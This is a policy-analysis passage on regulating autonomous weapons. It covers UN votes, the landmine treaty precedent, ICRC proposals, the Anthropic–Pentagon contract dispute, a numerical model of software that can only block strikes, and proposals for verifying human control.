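The General Assembly can act by majority. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against its resolution on autonomous weapons, though the United States joined the opponents in 2025. The 2026 resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, but a large majority could use the Assembly to start negotiating a treaty without the states that object.

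Governments did something similar with landmines. When the CCW produced only weak limits on anti-personnel mines, a group of states negotiated a ban outside it, which they signed in 1997. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave. All five border Russia, and they had concluded that it was too dangerous to obey the ban when Russia did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and its inspectors would have to check software, which is harder than counting mines.

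At the September meeting, South Africa, India and South Korea all warned against splitting the talks between forums. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, so its warning cannot simply be a way to delay one. A treaty that the main producers don't join might still influence what other states buy and what the public tolerates, but it would not directly restrain the armed forces most likely to automate targeting.

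In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed narrower rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radar stations. That would exclude a house that becomes a target only because fighters are using it. Three days after the Geneva conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), a post on the organisation's law blog, repeated the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

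This line fits the evidence about machines fairly well. Software can often recognise a tank from its shape, but a farmer and a fighter without a uniform may look identical. The ban would hardly limit a navy that expects to fight ships, but it would be a much greater handicap for an army that is short of soldiers and relies on drones to stop infantry. The rule for objects also depends on correct records, and the American database listed the Minab school as part of a naval base.

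### Promises that cost little

States have agreed more easily to rules that restrict them less. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised legal reviews, testing, training against automation bias, oversight by senior officials, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, bans no weapon and has no inspectors. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

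Most of these measures help a state even if its rivals do not adopt them. An army that trains its officers to catch software errors will shoot down fewer of its own aircraft. The promises are therefore easy to keep, but the declaration adds little to what a careful army would do anyway. Even voluntary promises can lose support. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles on military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

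An early version of the American declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping later affirmed the principle jointly in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their affirmation was one sentence in the account of the meeting, with no text to ratify and no means of inspection.

One reason it was possible is that neither country needed a machine to launch its missiles. Each has weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack and strike back later, so saving a few minutes would gain little, while a false alarm could destroy both countries. This resembles the version of the two-state game in which a machine's errors do so much harm that keeping human approval is better whatever the rival does, so neither president had to trust the other.

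Few people make nuclear launch decisions, and they expect almost never to make one. But commanders in a conventional war may approve hundreds of attacks a day, and some of their targets move within minutes. The Lima sentence also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings that lead to it. If software had misread the sunlight on the clouds in 1983, Stanislav Petrov's superiors would still have made any launch decision themselves, but after receiving a false warning.

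### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also refuse to supply the software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 that was worth up to $200 million and forbade some uses of the models. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop two of its restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

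Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

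Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

By their own accounts, the Pentagon and Anthropic agreed on what the armed forces should do that year but disagreed on who could change that later. The Pentagon had a serious argument: voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working in the middle of an operation. Anthropic also had a serious argument, because "lawful" is a weak limit when no law specifically forbids the weapon and the department writes its own policy. ARI reads the Pentagon's stance as preferring to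 keep every capability rather than accept the company's safeguards.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at foreign threats. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

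OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It promised that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The relevant Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack and which the Pentagon can amend.

A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard if another supplier will take its place. It may still delay a government when only one or two companies have a good enough product, and it makes public a choice that officials might have made in secret. But Anthropic's restriction on weapons would not have protected the school in Minab, which American missiles hit the day after the deadline passed. Claude was part of Maven, and commanders were approving the strikes.

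Voters might support such a refusal, since people in the nine-country survey liked fully autonomous lethal force least. Yet Jungherr and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support its military use. They suggest some of these people may see AI as a dangerous necessity, which is how a state in a security dilemma reasons.

### Software that can stop an attack but not start one

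A technical compromise would let software block an attack but never order one. A person would choose the target and approve the strike. The software would then check for reasons to stop, such as a school on a public map, a child in the picture or a friendly unit nearby. This would keep the blocking half of Arkin's ethical governor but remove the power to fire. A person would still make the decision to kill, which is what people with moral objections to machines killing people want.

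The benefit of having software check officers' approvals depends on whether people and software make the same mistakes. Suppose officers consider 1,000 proposed strikes and approve 850, including 50 that are unlawful, or 5 per cent of the proposals. If the software misses 30 per cent of unlawful strikes and its errors are unrelated to the officers' errors, it stops 35 of the 50 and lets 15 through, or 1.5 per cent of the proposals.

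Now suppose that people and software rely on the same outdated database. If it lists a school as a naval base, both will accept it, and nearly all 50 wrongful attacks will go ahead. If a share *s* of the mistakes comes from such a common source, the software misses all of those and 30 per cent of the rest, so the percentage of proposals that become wrongful attacks is

5 × (*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)).

The software also blocks some lawful strikes by mistake. If it blocks 5 per cent of the 800 lawful strikes, it stops 40, whatever the value of *s*.

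| Mistakes from a shared source | Wrongful attacks stopped | Wrongful attacks that go ahead | Lawful strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 15 (1.5%) | 40 |
| Half | 17 or 18 | 32 or 33 (3.25%) | 40 |
| 90 per cent | 3 or 4 | 46 or 47 (4.65%) | 40 |
| All | 0 | 50 (5%) | 40 |

A commander who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target would accept the software in the top two rows. The same commander would reject it in the third row, because it prevents 3.5 wrongful attacks, which are as bad as 31.5 missed targets, but adds 40 missed targets. A commander who considers the two errors equally bad would reject the software in every row.

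Fewer valid strikes are lost if people can recheck the blocked ones. In the top row, they would have 75 to review, which would take about 19 hours at 15 minutes each. But more than half of those blocks would be wrong, so officers might start to overrule them out of habit.

People might also become careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If their errors and the software's are independent, carelessness would cancel the whole benefit only if people wrongly approved more than 16.7 per cent of proposals, over three times as many as before. If people and the software share a database, any extra carelessness would lead directly to more wrongful attacks.

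The software's independence therefore matters more than its sophistication. It should use recent images and public lists of schools and hospitals rather than the file that produced the target. Preferably, it should also come from a different supplier. The check that Palantir added to Maven after Minab is close to this design because it flags problems for people to consider, but its value also depends on where it gets its information.

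A stop-only check could be especially useful on a drone that has lost its link to the pilot. Software on board could turn the drone away from a child who runs into view, but could not choose another target. An enemy could exploit this check by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. That would be a war crime, but armies sometimes break the laws of war.

The design is poorly suited to missile defence, because wrongly blocking defensive fire could let a missile sink the ship, and a person may not have time to start that fire. It also doesn't remove the fear that a rival's machines will act sooner, because someone must still approve each strike.

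### What a rival could check

| Measure | Could a rival verify it? | What it costs a state that complies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The text is public, but a rival cannot inspect the reviews | Some delay, though officials can waive the reviews |
| A person must approve every attack | Hardly at all | Little against buildings, a great deal against missiles or under jamming |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Partly, from wreckage and recordings after an attack | Little at sea, more for an army short of infantry |
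| Political Declaration | No | Mainly money and time for testing and training |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | Almost nothing for a state whose weapons can survive an attack |
| A supplier's refusal | Only if the dispute becomes public | Little if another supplier is as good |
| Stop-only software | No | Some lawful targets, but perhaps fewer deaths among its own troops |

Nobody can verify most of these measures, so whether they survive depends mainly on the factor in the last column. It therefore makes sense to set separate human approval rules for different situations. A state could require a person to check a recent image before any strike on a fixed site and lose almost nothing, even against a rival that checks nothing. But it might refuse to wait for a person when a missile is two seconds away. A treaty that demanded the same level of control in both cases would give the state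 a reason to reject the whole rule.

Records might make it possible to check some of the more demanding promises. In a 2013 paper, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each attack, showing what the operator saw and ordered. The state would compute a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and give the code to an international body but keep the record secret. If someone later alleged that a machine had acted alone, inspectors could ask for the record and check that it matched the code.

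Such a system could reveal that a government had edited a record after a massacre, but not whether the officer who approved the strike had really thought about it. A government could also leave its worst attacks out of the system, so inspectors would need other evidence that an attack had happened, such as missile fragments or a survivor's video, before they could ask for the missing file.
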